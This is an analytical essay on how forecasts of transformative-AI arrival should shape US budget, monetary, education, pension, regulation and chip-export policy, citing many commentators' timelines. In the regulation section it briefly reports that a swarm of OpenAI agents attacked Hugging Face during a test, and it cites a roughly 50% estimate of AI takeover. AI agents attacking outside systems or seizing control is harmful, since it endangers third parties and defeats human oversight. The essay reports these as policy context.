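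Higher interest rates could cancel much of the gain from growth. CBO's *The Long-Term Budget Outlook Under Alternative Scenarios*, an older analysis, estimated that debt would be 137% of GDP in 2053 if productivity grew 0.5 percentage points a year faster than expected, and 228% if it grew 0.5 points slower. The baseline was 181%, according to *CBO's Alternative Long-Term Budget Projections* from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), which campaigns for lower deficits. If the average interest rate on the debt rose to 5.8% by 2053 instead of 4%, debt would reach 231%. That difference of less than two points in the interest rate would raise debt slightly more than the faster productivity growth would lower it.

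The Brookings estimate for interest looks low by comparison. Bove reports an extra cost of about $60 billion in 2036, when the CBO expects the government to owe over $50 trillion. That is equivalent to raising the average interest rate by only about 0.1 percentage points. If rates rise about as much as productivity growth does, as the CBO assumes, a once-in-a-generation boom should add considerably more to interest costs.

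The most pessimistic result comes from an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner. In its model, faster productivity growth leaves the deficit at 7.9% of GDP instead of 7.2%, because health and interest costs rise by more than revenue. This result is an outlier, since growth improves the budget on balance in the Yale, Brookings and Dynan models. But it shows that even the direction of the effect depends on assumptions about health spending and interest rates.

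### The Treasury's case

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that the US can grow out of its debt if GDP rises faster than borrowing. He took office with targets of 3% real growth and a deficit of 3% of GDP by 2028. With 2% inflation, meeting both targets would make the ratio of debt to GDP fall and eventually settle at about 63%. If growth reached 3% but the deficit stayed at 6% of GDP, the ratio would instead rise towards 126%.

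The CBO expects a deficit of 6% in 2028, according to the trade magazine Treasury & Risk (2026). The CBO also doubts that the administration's tax cuts, tariffs and deregulation will put the economy on a faster growth path.

The administration also uses AI to argue for lower interest rates. The journalists Lawder and Cowan describe AI productivity gains as central to its demands, and report that Kevin Warsh adopted the argument as nominee to chair the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The usual reasoning is that AI lets the economy produce more without pushing up prices, so the central bank can safely keep rates low.

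This could be right for a few years, letting the Treasury borrow cheaply, even if faster growth raises interest rates in the long run. But low rates alone would not solve the problem. Dynan and colleagues estimate that if interest rates did not rise at all in their mildest scenario, debt in 2056 would be a further 12 percentage points lower, at 124% of GDP, which is still well above today's level.

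### Would Congress save the money?

Public-choice economists, who study politicians and voters as people pursuing their own interests, would not expect Congress to use an AI windfall to reduce the debt. Members can win votes now by spending the money or cutting taxes, while much of the benefit of lower debt goes to people who can't yet vote.

The budget models are vulnerable to this objection. In the mildest scenario from Dynan and colleagues, faster growth lowers the debt ratio by 39 percentage points by 2056, and 30 of those points come from government spending growing more slowly than GDP. Higher revenue relative to GDP contributes only two points. The remaining seven come from existing debt shrinking relative to GDP, after allowing for higher interest rates.

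For that to happen, Congress would have to let many programmes shrink relative to the economy. Discretionary spending, which it sets each year for purposes such as defence, research and transport, would fall from 6.1% of GDP in 2025 to 4.5% in 2056. Past Congresses have not done this. Dynan and colleagues find no trend in defence spending relative to GDP over the past three decades, and none in revenue or other discretionary spending over the past six. They warn that the improvement could be "at least partly illusory".

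If all non-interest spending grew as fast as GDP, only about nine of the 39 points would remain. This probably overstates the loss, because some of the saving comes automatically from linking existing retirees' Social Security benefits to prices, and will continue unless Congress changes the law.

The objection is stronger still if the gains go to owners of capital. The CBO projects that spending apart from interest will be about 20% of GDP in 2036. If Congress kept it at that share, every extra $100 of GDP would add $20 of spending but only $15 of tax revenue, at the rate Dynan and colleagues assume for capital income. Growth would then increase the government's borrowing in dollars, though the old debt would still shrink relative to the economy.

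The 1990s provide some evidence for both sides. Bove cites earlier Brookings research that found the technology boom raised tax revenue by 2.2% of GDP, and says the deficit shrank by roughly 60% between 1992 and 2002. So Congress did not immediately spend all the extra revenue, but the gains had eroded within a decade.

More recently, the CBO estimated that the 2025 reconciliation act, the administration's main tax and spending law, would add $4.7 trillion to deficits from 2026 to 2035. That averages $470 billion a year, more than twice the extra revenue in Yale's rapid-growth scenario for 2030. Higher tariffs reduced projected deficits over the same period by $3 trillion.

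Riedl (2026) concludes in *Even an AI-Sparked Economic Miracle Will Not Save the Federal Budget* that Congress should act now and not wait for AI. But the incentives that would lead politicians to spend a windfall also discourage them from raising taxes before one arrives. And if they do spend it, the public still gets better services or lower taxes, so the money is lost only to people who had counted on it to reduce the debt.

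### Growth beyond the models

Someone who expects transformative AI could reasonably object that none of these models tests their view. In the fastest scenario from Dynan and colleagues, the economy is 35% larger after 30 years than it would otherwise be. An economy growing by 10% a year instead of 2% would be that much larger after about four years.

The Yale and Brookings projections also stop in 2035 and 2036. The advisers Ana and Ben both have a median forecast of 2036, so they place half of their probability after the projections end. They can therefore learn more from the projections about an ordinary technology boom than about the event they are forecasting.

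With growth that fast, the low tax rate on capital would matter much less. Suppose Congress kept spending at the dollar amounts in the CBO's projection and interest rates didn't change. If the government collected 15% of the extra income, GDP in 2036 would need to be about 15% above the projection to bring the deficit below 4% of GDP. If it collected 25.9%, GDP would need to be about 10% above the projection. Growth of 10% a year would pass either target within about two years.

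But AI powerful enough to cause such growth might also displace far more workers than the models assume. The US labour force is about 170 million people. If half of them lost their jobs and the government paid each $42,000 a year, the cost would be about $3.6 trillion, more than the deficit the CBO projects for 2036. If GDP had already doubled, the payments would be less than 4% of GDP, and a 15% tax on the extra income would cover them almost twice over. If the job losses came first, while GDP was still close to the CBO's projection, the same payments would more than double the deficit.

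## Which other long-term policies depend on the date?

When governments build sea walls, train doctors or set up pension schemes, they also pay now for benefits that come decades later, and transformative AI might arrive before then. The arrival date matters most for a policy if its benefits come late, AI would cancel or replace them, and the government can't start the policy later. A government that has to decide this year must rely on a forecast, unlike one that can cheaply postpone a project and see how AI develops.

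### How a short timeline shrinks a benefit

Suppose a policy yields a benefit worth b every year for ever, and the government discounts future benefits at 3% a year. If nothing interrupts it, the policy is worth b/0.03 today, or about 33b. Now suppose that there is a constant yearly chance λ (lambda) that transformative AI arrives and makes the benefit worthless from then on. The benefit due in year t counts only if AI has not arrived by then, which has a probability of e^(−λt), and discounting multiplies it by a further e^(−0.03t). Adding up all the years gives

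present value = b/(0.03 + λ).

The chance of AI therefore has the same effect as a higher discount rate. If λ is 10%, the median arrival is about seven years away and the policy is worth only 7.7b. A project would have to return 13% of its cost each year, instead of 3%, to be worth building.

Few benefits would vanish completely, though. If a share k of the benefit survives AI's arrival, the formula gains a second term:

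present value = b/(0.03 + λ) + λ/(0.03 + λ) × kb/0.03.

With λ at 10%, the results are:

| Share of the benefit that survives (k) | Value if benefits start now | Value if benefits start in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.7b | 0.6b |
| 0.5 | 20.5b | 9.4b |
| 1 | 33.3b | 18.3b |
| 2 | 59.0b | 36.0b |

The date makes no difference when k is 1, but an earlier arrival makes the policy more valuable when k is above 1. If the benefits start in 20 years, raising k from 0 to 0.5 makes the policy about 16 times as valuable.

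The table keeps the discount rate at 3% throughout. Under the Ramsey relation, fast growth would raise it, because extra money matters less to people who are richer. If the rate rose to 7% when AI arrived, a benefit that started now and survived in full would be worth about 19b instead of 33b. This reduction applies to benefits that amount to extra income, but a richer society would probably not value a life saved any less.

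### Climate and health aid

The forum post *Will AGI arrive before the worst climate tipping points* suggests that people who think AGI will be very dangerous, or powerful enough to make climate change much easier to deal with, should prioritize AI safety over climate change because AGI is coming sooner. The post also raises the main objection, that AGI might come late, leaving climate change as a serious risk in the meantime.

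Cutting emissions clearly has late benefits, and it is hard to postpone because much of the carbon dioxide emitted today will stay in the air for centuries. The dispute is therefore mostly about k. If AI made it cheap to remove carbon from the air, cutting a tonne today would save only the small cost of removing it later. But someone would still have to build the machines, and removing carbon would not bring back an extinct species or quickly rebuild an ice sheet. Rapid growth might also increase emissions before clean energy caught up.

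Suppose someone thinks AI is equally likely to make today's emissions cuts worthless or to leave their value unchanged. Their average k is 0.5, so if the benefits start in 20 years, they should value the cuts at about half of what they would without AI. That could change which climate projects are worth funding, but it wouldn't justify abandoning them all.

Health aid often brings benefits much sooner. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Gates's Controversial COP Challenge*, which is not about AI, contrasts cutting a ton of carbon, which improves lives in the future, with vaccinating a child, which protects a life now. A short timeline strengthens the case for the vaccine. With λ at 10%, a benefit that arrives within a year loses at most about 10% of its expected value, even if AI's arrival would make it worthless. A donor who delays also can't make up for it by vaccinating more children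 later, because some children will already have died.

Most of the years of life that a childhood vaccine saves are decades away. If AI killed everyone in ten years, the vaccine would have given a child ten more years instead of perhaps sixty. If AI went well, the child might live longer and much more comfortably than people now expect. So two donors with the same timeline could disagree about the value of a vaccine because one thinks AI is more likely to kill everyone.

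Someone might also argue that AI will soon cure malaria anyway. That is a reason to spend less on malaria research that would take 20 years, but not to spend less on bed nets for this year's rainy season.

### Education

A student who spends four years on a degree might then earn an extra b a year for 40 years. At a discount rate of 3%, the extra earnings are worth about 20.7b when the course begins. If λ is 10% and AI would eliminate the extra earnings, they are worth 4.5b. For a child starting school who will start work in 12 years, the same extra earnings fall in value from 16.3b to 1.6b.

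Taken literally, these numbers support spending much less on schools. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, thinks rapid progress would require profound changes to education and training (Barr 2026, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*). He describes a "jobless boom" in which AI displaces many professional and service workers and leaves a large share of the population essentially unemployable. If AI spreads gradually, he expects students to adjust their choices and many workers to retrain. He wants society to start preparing now, while adoption is still early, although he finds the record of past efforts to help displaced workers discouraging.

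The calculation also uses too early a date. A degree keeps its value in the job market until employers actually use AI to do the work. And much of the benefit of school doesn't depend on children's future wages. Children learn to read and get on with other people, and their parents can go to work.

Even the effect on wages is uncertain. Barr cites research suggesting that AI could automate well-paid information work and increase relative demand for jobs that need less education. He also cites evidence that highly educated people and high earners use generative AI more, which could widen their lead over other workers. An accountancy degree might therefore lose value while training as an electrician becomes more valuable, or educated workers might benefit most as long as they still have jobs.

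If a government cut schooling and AI then came late, the affected children would earn less for much of their lives. The government could reduce this risk by keeping basic schooling intact, shortening some specialised courses instead, and offering adults more training later.

### Pensions

Kling's race between computing and Medicare was partly about whether growth would make pension reform unnecessary. For workers, it also matters who receives the income from that growth. If everyone becomes rich, today's pension contributions will look unnecessary. But Barr warns that in a jobless boom the gains could go to a small group of capital owners and "AI superstars". A worker who lost her job and had no share in those gains would need her pension even more than she does now.

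The value of a pension after AI depends on how the scheme raises its money. Suppose AI increases GDP by half while the share of GDP that goes to workers falls from 60% to 40%. Total wages stay the same, so a scheme that relies on payroll taxes collects no more than before. Income from capital more than doubles, so a scheme that has invested its members' contributions in a wide range of companies should do much better.

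Pension reforms are also easier to cancel than to rush. A government could legislate now to raise the retirement age in 2040, then repeal the law in 2035 if AI had made the country rich. If it waited until 2040, workers would have no time to save more or change their plans, so even a minister who expects advanced AI soon could reasonably vote for the reform now.

### Interest rates

The interest-rate debate is different because it concerns how AI affects prices, and because a central bank can change its rate every few weeks. Before he became chairman of the Federal Reserve, Kevin Warsh argued that an AI boom would permit lower rates. In December 2025 he called AI the "most productivity-enhancing wave of our lifetimes", according to GlobeSt's *Trump's Fed Pick Faces Skepticism Over AI-Driven Growth* (2026). He also called it a "significant disinflationary force", meaning that it would slow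 price rises, in a late 2025 newspaper article quoted in Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026).

The main reply is that AI will raise the neutral rate, the interest rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy. Barr expects this because companies will invest more and households will save less. If the neutral rate rises from 3% to 4% and the Fed leaves its own rate at 3%, its policy starts to stimulate the economy. Barr concludes that the AI boom is unlikely to be a reason for lower rates. Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, also expects persistent productivity growth to raise the neutral rate, "at least temporarily", according to American Banker's *Fed’s Jefferson wary of inflationary pressure from AI*.

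Lower inflation could offset some of this. Roubini (2026), in *Kevin Warsh's Rude Awakening*, points out that AI might raise the real (inflation-adjusted) neutral rate while reducing inflation. If the real neutral rate rose from 1% to 2% and inflation fell from 3% to 2%, the nominal neutral rate would stay at 4%. The Roosevelt Institute's *What Kevin Warsh Should Consider If He Wants to Lower Interest Rates* suggests that Warsh could make a more rigorous case for lower rates by arguing that the neutral rate is falling. He would then need to explain why other forces outweigh the demand for investment and the fall in saving.

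Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, thinks the right interest-rate policy depends on whether people expect an AI productivity boom. Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026) reports that he compares 1995, when a productivity surge had begun but few people had recognised it, with 1999, when everyone was celebrating it and share prices reflected it. If few people expect the boom, companies can produce more before people start spending their future income, which leaves more room for low rates. If people do expect it, they may spend first and cause inflation. A central banker with a short AI timeline therefore has a better case for cutting rates if the public doesn't share that timeline.

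So far, the spending seems to have come first. Employ America's *Home Alone Lost in the Eccles Building* reports that many of Warsh's colleagues accept that AI could eventually reduce inflation, but that none of them shares his view that it will happen soon. Warsh's *In Our Time* (August 2026) attributes more than half of that year's growth in business investment to the AI build-out, and asks whether AI will produce a lasting rise in productivity and, if so, when. With inflation at 3.7%, Warsh said the Fed should focus mainly on prices.

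The Fed then raised its rate by a quarter of a point on 16 September (Irwin, 2026, *Fed raises rates a quarter point in first move of Warsh era*). In October, Warsh said that AI was affecting demand before supply, though he still expected it to increase supply in the medium term (Asianet Newsable, 2026, *Fed Chair refrains on rate moves, calls AI a 'positive supply shock'*). The Fed later held its rate at 3.75–4%, and Omni's *Fed ser behov av fler höjningar* reports that nearly all its policymakers thought further rises would probably be necessary.

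Warsh remains optimistic about growth, and said on 16 November that AI could keep it substantially above its long-run average (Rugaber, 2026, *Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*). He did not mention inflation, although many of his colleagues blame data centres for accelerating price rises. Demand for chips and other components has made consumer electronics more expensive, and in October smartphone prices rose at the fastest pace on record.

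Warsh may still be right about the medium term. But the Fed can cut rates once the extra productivity appears, so it doesn't have to base its decision on a predicted date. Waiting too long will leave some people out of work unnecessarily for a while, while cutting too early will add to inflation that is already well above the Fed's 2% target.

A jobless boom would make the decision harder. Unemployment would rise, and politicians would probably demand lower rates. Barr warns that monetary policy can help in an ordinary downturn but can't restore jobs that AI has permanently removed, and that it could be hard to tell at the time which kind of job loss was happening. If AI disappointed investors and the companies that had borrowed to build data centres couldn't repay their loans, the Fed might also have to cut rates to limit the damage.

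### Choosing when nobody knows the date

Most forecasters are too uncertain for a single λ to describe their beliefs. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that λ is 20% and a 50% chance that transformative AI will never come. The average λ is still 10%. But if AI would make the benefit worthless, the policy is now worth 18.8b rather than 7.7b, because there is a 50% chance that the benefit continues for ever.

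If the policy costs 15b, a government that used only the average λ would reject it. One that considered both possibilities would expect a net gain of 3.8b from starting now. If waiting five years wouldn't raise the cost, that government should wait, because its expected gain would rise to 6.2b. If AI is coming, it would probably have arrived by then, and the government would have saved its money. So even with the same forecast, a government's decision to start a project now might depend on whether the project can wait.

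In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues for considering the whole range of dates, and he illustrates this by dividing Kokotajlo's forecast into US presidential terms. The forecast gives a 28% chance that AI as capable as top human experts arrives in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% after that. A government that planned only for the next term, the most likely one, would probably be wrong.

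Ord recommends hedging by giving early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because that is when the world will be least prepared. This still leaves room for slower projects. If someone's best project would take five to ten years to produce results, he guesses that it would remain their best about half the time after accounting for AI. He also expects the world of 2035 to have different leaders, technologies and public attitudes to AI, so plans that depend on today's politics become less useful the later AI arrives.

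How far to hedge depends partly on how much good the preparations can do. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* recommends weighing both the probability of each scenario and how much good resources could do in it. Ben, one of the two advisers who share a median of 2036, gives transformative AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 40% chance of arriving between 2031 and 2050. He should put an extra dollar into preparing for the earlier period if it would do more than 1.6 times as much good there as in the later one. Ana, who puts the chances at 5% and 90%, would need it to do more than 18 times as much good.

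Early preparation might well do more good, partly because fewer people are working on it at that stage. But Forethought notes that a longer wait gives people time to gather resources and improve their strategy, so an extra dollar might achieve more if they saved it.

Governments can also prepare without committing most of the money. Congress could pass a law now that would start payments to displaced workers only if employment fell below a set level. If AI came late, the law would cost little beyond drafting it and keeping the payment system ready. If millions of people lost their jobs within a year, Congress might not have time to design a new scheme.

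## Do short timelines lead to one view of AI regulation and chip exports?

Many of the best-known people in the debate over AI regulation don't hold the views their timelines would suggest. Regulation looks like the area where timelines should matter most, because a rule against building a dangerous AI system is useless once a company has built one. On that reasoning, people who expect such systems soon would want strict rules now, and people who expect them late would not.

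### Halting or slowing

Eli Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, thinks a superhuman AI researcher is likely during 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wants the US to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would want the US to resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and says this can't wait until 2027, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

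Anthropic's Dario Amodei agrees that AI is advancing too fast, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls stopping or pausing it infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first and because its benefits will be great. He proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly better model to improve its successors. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own.

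Lifland estimates that the longer waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A fourteen-day waiting period would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing down to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) still wants to stop the car, but says he should have written 85 instead of 50.

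Much of this dispute is about how long safety research will take. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so he sees an agreement with China as probably essential.

Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation and a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, expects much faster progress within a year or two. According to the introduction to his lectures, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He thinks we should probably slow AI development now, until we have the security and governance to slow it more sharply later.

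Amodei's record shows that a person's timeline does little to determine which regulation they support. In January 2025 he expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027, yet the regulation Anthropic supported that year mostly required AI companies to disclose their safety procedures, tests and incidents. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he expected "powerful AI" if progress continued for another year or two, so if anything his date had moved later. But he now wanted mandatory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

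The evidence had changed, because Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had proved so good at finding security holes that Amodei considered the danger undeniable. By September he also wanted a slowdown, because he thought AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a test in July. He also thought extra time had become more useful. He writes that slowing down in 2023 to study the alignment of that year's weak models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

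### Dean Ball's case for waiting

Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, said in a September 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin that superintelligence had an 80–90% chance of arriving within 20 years. He didn't give a ten-year figure, but if the yearly chance were constant, the chance within ten years would be 55–68%, which would make his timeline short. He nevertheless opposed most early regulation.

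Ball mainly argues that regulation creates path dependency. Companies and agencies organise themselves around the first rules, which then become hard to change even if they address the wrong problem. Lawmakers might concentrate on rogue AI when the real danger was a handful of companies with too much power. They might regulate models according to the computing power used in training, when regulating companies according to their research spending would work better. They might also cripple open-source AI, which could be the best counterweight to an AI company worth $50 trillion.

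Some basic facts about the technology are still unknown, such as how future systems might learn on the job. They might keep more and more text in their working memory, or change their own internal parameters as they go, and Ball thinks the two methods would need completely different kinds of oversight. He also thinks a government needs more confidence in a forecast before imposing it on millions of people than a private person needs before betting on it.

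He makes exceptions for well-defined threats, such as future quantum computers that could break today's encryption, and for biosecurity and cybersecurity, where specific technical defences exist. He opposed SB 1047, California's 2024 bill on catastrophic AI risks, but supported its successor, SB 53, after the new reasoning models impressed him.

The obvious objection to Ball's case is that it may be too late to act once the problem takes shape. Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that a technology's effects are hard to foresee until they are hard to control. Ball argues convincingly that the effects are hard to foresee. But his case also depends on the early accidents being mild and on Congress responding before the severe ones, and Congress can take several years to act.

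Ball's emphasis has since changed. In *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, which he wrote in May 2026 after Mythos appeared, he says catastrophic risks are a classic case where regulation is often necessary, though he still fears that an overreaction could do more damage than an underreaction. He joined OpenAI in July, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Brings In Ex-Trump AI Advisor Dean Ball*, so he now works for a company that the rules would bind. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that in October he urged a Harvard audience to reject what he called the industry's "silent consensus" that machines will inevitably replace humans as the driving force of society. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a hostile account of the same lecture, says he favours clearer constraints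 on AI systems and perhaps even nationalisation, but the nationalisation claim needs better evidence than a critic's summary.

### People who doubt that it is close

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that larger language models alone won't produce AGI. He has also been among the most vocal advocates of regulation. He signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models, and told the US Senate that year that AI systems should pass a safety review before wide release, as new drugs do. He worries more about unreliable systems and irresponsible companies than about superintelligence, so his case for regulation is not much weaker if AGI is far off.

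Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, also doubts that language models lead to human-level intelligence, but he opposes regulating AI research. In 2023 he compared this to regulating jet airliners in 1925, before anyone had invented them. His timeline is shorter than that comparison suggests. In October 2024 he wrote that human-level AI would take several years if not a decade, possibly much longer, and that this was not far from what Sam Altman was saying. He disagrees with the AI companies about which methods will work, though people often think the disagreement is about timing.

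The most developed policy for a slow transition comes from the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, because firms have to turn new methods into products and then reorganise their work around them. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and the flow of work. Dean Ball, in his essay *2023*, reads them as saying that AI will follow the wild and unpredictable pattern of earlier general-purpose technologies, which people can still influence.

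Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, and they oppose restricting who may have powerful models. If one company trains its model to refuse to write phishing emails, a criminal can use another model, but a good email filter catches phishing no matter who wrote it. They also think that keeping AI in a few hands would concentrate power and leave society exposed if the restrictions failed.

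Filters work better against phishing than against pandemics. Amodei points out that attackers with biological weapons have a strong advantage over defenders. Resilience also takes years to build, so if Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about the speed of AI, society might face its first serious attack before its defences are finished.

People who doubt superintelligence don't necessarily favor light regulation either. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a 2026 reply to a proposed treaty banning the technology, dismisses the fear of runaway AI as science fiction. But it still calls for experts to monitor, test and approve at least the more powerful systems, which is close to what Amodei asked for in June.

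| Person | Expectation | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 without a slowdown | Pause now, then seek a deal with China |
| Christiano | Much faster progress within a year or two | Probably slow down now and prepare to brake harder |
| Amodei | "Powerful AI" if progress continues for another year or two | Mandatory testing and a slower pace, but no pause |
| Ball, in 2025 | 80–90% chance of superintelligence within 20 years | Transparency and narrow measures; wait before doing more |
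| LeCun | Several years to a decade or more, using new methods | Don't regulate research |
| Marcus | Not from larger language models alone | Safety review before wide release |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Transformation over decades | Resilience; don't restrict access to models |
| Author of the Persuasion essay | Doubts runaway superintelligence | Testing and approval of powerful systems, but no ban |

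The table shows that people can expect short timelines without supporting regulation, and vice versa. It can't show how often the two views go together among experts or the public, since it lists prominent people who were chosen because they disagree.

### The beliefs that divide them

The case for delaying AI depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose a catastrophe would deprive the world of 50 years of AI's benefits, and a one-year delay would deprive it of one. The delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than two percentage points. For someone who puts that chance at 50%, as Christiano does for the fastest path, the delay needs to remove only a twenty-fifth of the risk. Someone who puts it at 1% should reject the delay even if it would remove the risk entirely. (Anyone who also counts the deaths would accept a delay for a much smaller reduction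 in risk.) This calculation does not include AI's arrival date, though that date affects how soon the decision has to be made.

Christiano and Amodei could also agree on the starting risk and still disagree about the delay, because its value depends on how much safety research can get done in a year.

Policy views also depend on what people expect to happen after AGI. If AI that matches human researchers can quickly build something far more capable, governments need rules in place beforehand. Ball expects the physical world to slow AI down, since companies must replace equipment and build infrastructure, which can take decades. That would leave time to notice a problem and respond. His view is therefore closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's than to Lifland's, even though he thinks superintelligence is very likely within 20 years.

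Delay matters less to people who distrust whoever would enforce it. Ball notes that governments sometimes find security holes and keep them secret for use in espionage, so a government that controlled a model like Mythos might leave the public's software less secure. He also told Mounk, in *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, that the Pentagon recently designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lift its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. That label is usually reserved for companies such as Huawei.

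Leicht's *Locked Down* describes two camps that both take frontier AI very seriously. Libertarians want to keep powerful AI available to everyone, while security hawks want the state to lock it down. A shorter timeline would make both positions more urgent without bringing them closer together.

People who expect powerful AI soon can also argue for moving faster, because of rivalry with China. President Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. If winning is that valuable and that close, a pause looks reckless to anyone who fears losing more than they fear the technology. Chinese state media called Amodei's proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance.

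### Chip exports

The US restricts sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the Biden administration's controls partly to a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance.

A short timeline supports a simple argument for the chip export controls. Colin Kahl writes in Foreign Affairs that American companies have about 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10%. If transformative AI arrives in three years, China won't have time to close that gap with its own chips, and any advanced chips it buys now could help train the decisive systems. Amodei thinks a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War, and he wants the controls expanded and tightened.

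If timelines are long, chip export controls may be counterproductive. They guarantee customers to Chinese chipmakers, which would otherwise have to compete with better American products, and they deprive American chipmakers of revenue for research. After 15 years, China might have a complete chip industry and no longer need anything the US could withhold.

Whether chip export controls help the US could depend on when the decisive AI systems arrive, as a rough model illustrates. On Kahl's figures, China has about 15% as much AI computing power as the US. If the controls lead China to build its own chips, and that figure grows by a fifth each year, it would reach 26% after three years, 50% after about six and a half, and 93% after ten. If China would have had a constant 50% without controls, then the controls would help the US only if the decisive systems arrived before the middle of 2033,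 and would hurt it after that.

The long-timeline case depends on the 50% and the growth rate, both of which are invented. China had set out to make its own chips years before the controls of 2022. If its chip industry would have grown just as fast without them, the controls never leave China with more computing power than it would otherwise have had. Restrictions on chipmaking machines also slow the industry that restrictions on chips encourage, so someone with a long timeline could consistently want to sell China the chips and withhold the machines.

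The short-timeline case has weaknesses too. A new restriction does nothing about chips already running in Chinese data centres, so it would come too late to do much if the decisive systems were only a year away. A lead in chips also matters less if China can copy or steal the finished models. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it is entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing them.

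Even a large lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses it to slow down. Amodei wants to do that, but a government that believed in winning at all costs would not. Wiblin thinks tighter export controls would give the US more bargaining power if it ever wanted an AI treaty. The controls might also lead China to believe that the US wanted permanent superiority, which would make a treaty harder to reach.

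### Eight worlds

Jake Sullivan was US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, when the main chip controls came in. With Tal Feldman, a law student who has built AI systems for the government, he wrote *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), first published in Foreign Affairs. They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off for a long period, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing to the frontier. Two answers to each question give eight possible worlds. In the four where China is racing, they recommend these policies on chips:

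| | Copying is hard | Copying is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Tighten controls as far as anyone can enforce them | Essentially useless if China has good chips of its own; otherwise useful for buying time |
| AI levels off | Keep controls, but don't obstruct the spread of American AI abroad | Little benefit; in extreme cases they could help China win customers |

The advice differs more across the table's columns than across its rows. Two officials who both expect superintelligence could reasonably disagree about chip controls if only one of them thought China could copy American breakthroughs within months. Sullivan and Feldman give less specific advice about chips for scenarios where China isn't racing. Even then, if superintelligence is coming and copying is hard, they would still protect America's models and computing power and stop China from buying the intellectual property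 of failed AI companies.

None of their three questions is about when superintelligence will arrive. Arrival in 2028 and arrival in 2055 therefore fall in the same row, though the chip model above suggests opposite policies for them. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, reports that superintelligence could arrive in three to five years if scaling continues to work, as many leaders of AI companies believe it will. An official who expected it to take 30 years would need to consider whether the answers about copying and China would still be true by then.

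### Policies for any date

If the date is so uncertain, governments could look for policies that make sense whenever AI arrives. Ball includes transparency requirements and whistleblower protections among these, because they help in almost any future. Narayanan and Kapoor list incident reporting and whistleblower protection among measures that would help however AI develops. In a November 2025 essay in *Asterisk* magazine, they and members of the AI Futures Project agreed that transparency, auditing and reporting were worthwhile, despite expecting very different futures.

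These measures are worthwhile even if advanced AI is another 30 years away, because they cost little, start to work at once, and help with present harms. Ball notes that the technical fixes for a chatbot that fails to protect a suicidal teenager are much like those that would stop it from helping to build a bioweapon. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would also be useful, and the capacity to make vaccines quickly would help against natural pandemics even if AI progress stopped tomorrow.

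Transparency laws can be worth having on any timeline but still be too weak if advanced AI is only two years away, because a company can publish an honest account of a dangerous model and then release it. Amodei and Ball both backed SB 53, California's transparency law, in 2025, and a year later Amodei concluded that it was time to go beyond transparency. Politicians who have just passed a modest law may also feel they have dealt with the subject.

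Rules can also become outdated. Amodei says that when Anthropic gave itself a fixed list of safety requirements, unimportant items probably took up 95% of the effort, and the list probably missed some of the biggest risks. Anthropic could rewrite its list, but a legislature would find it much harder to rewrite a law.

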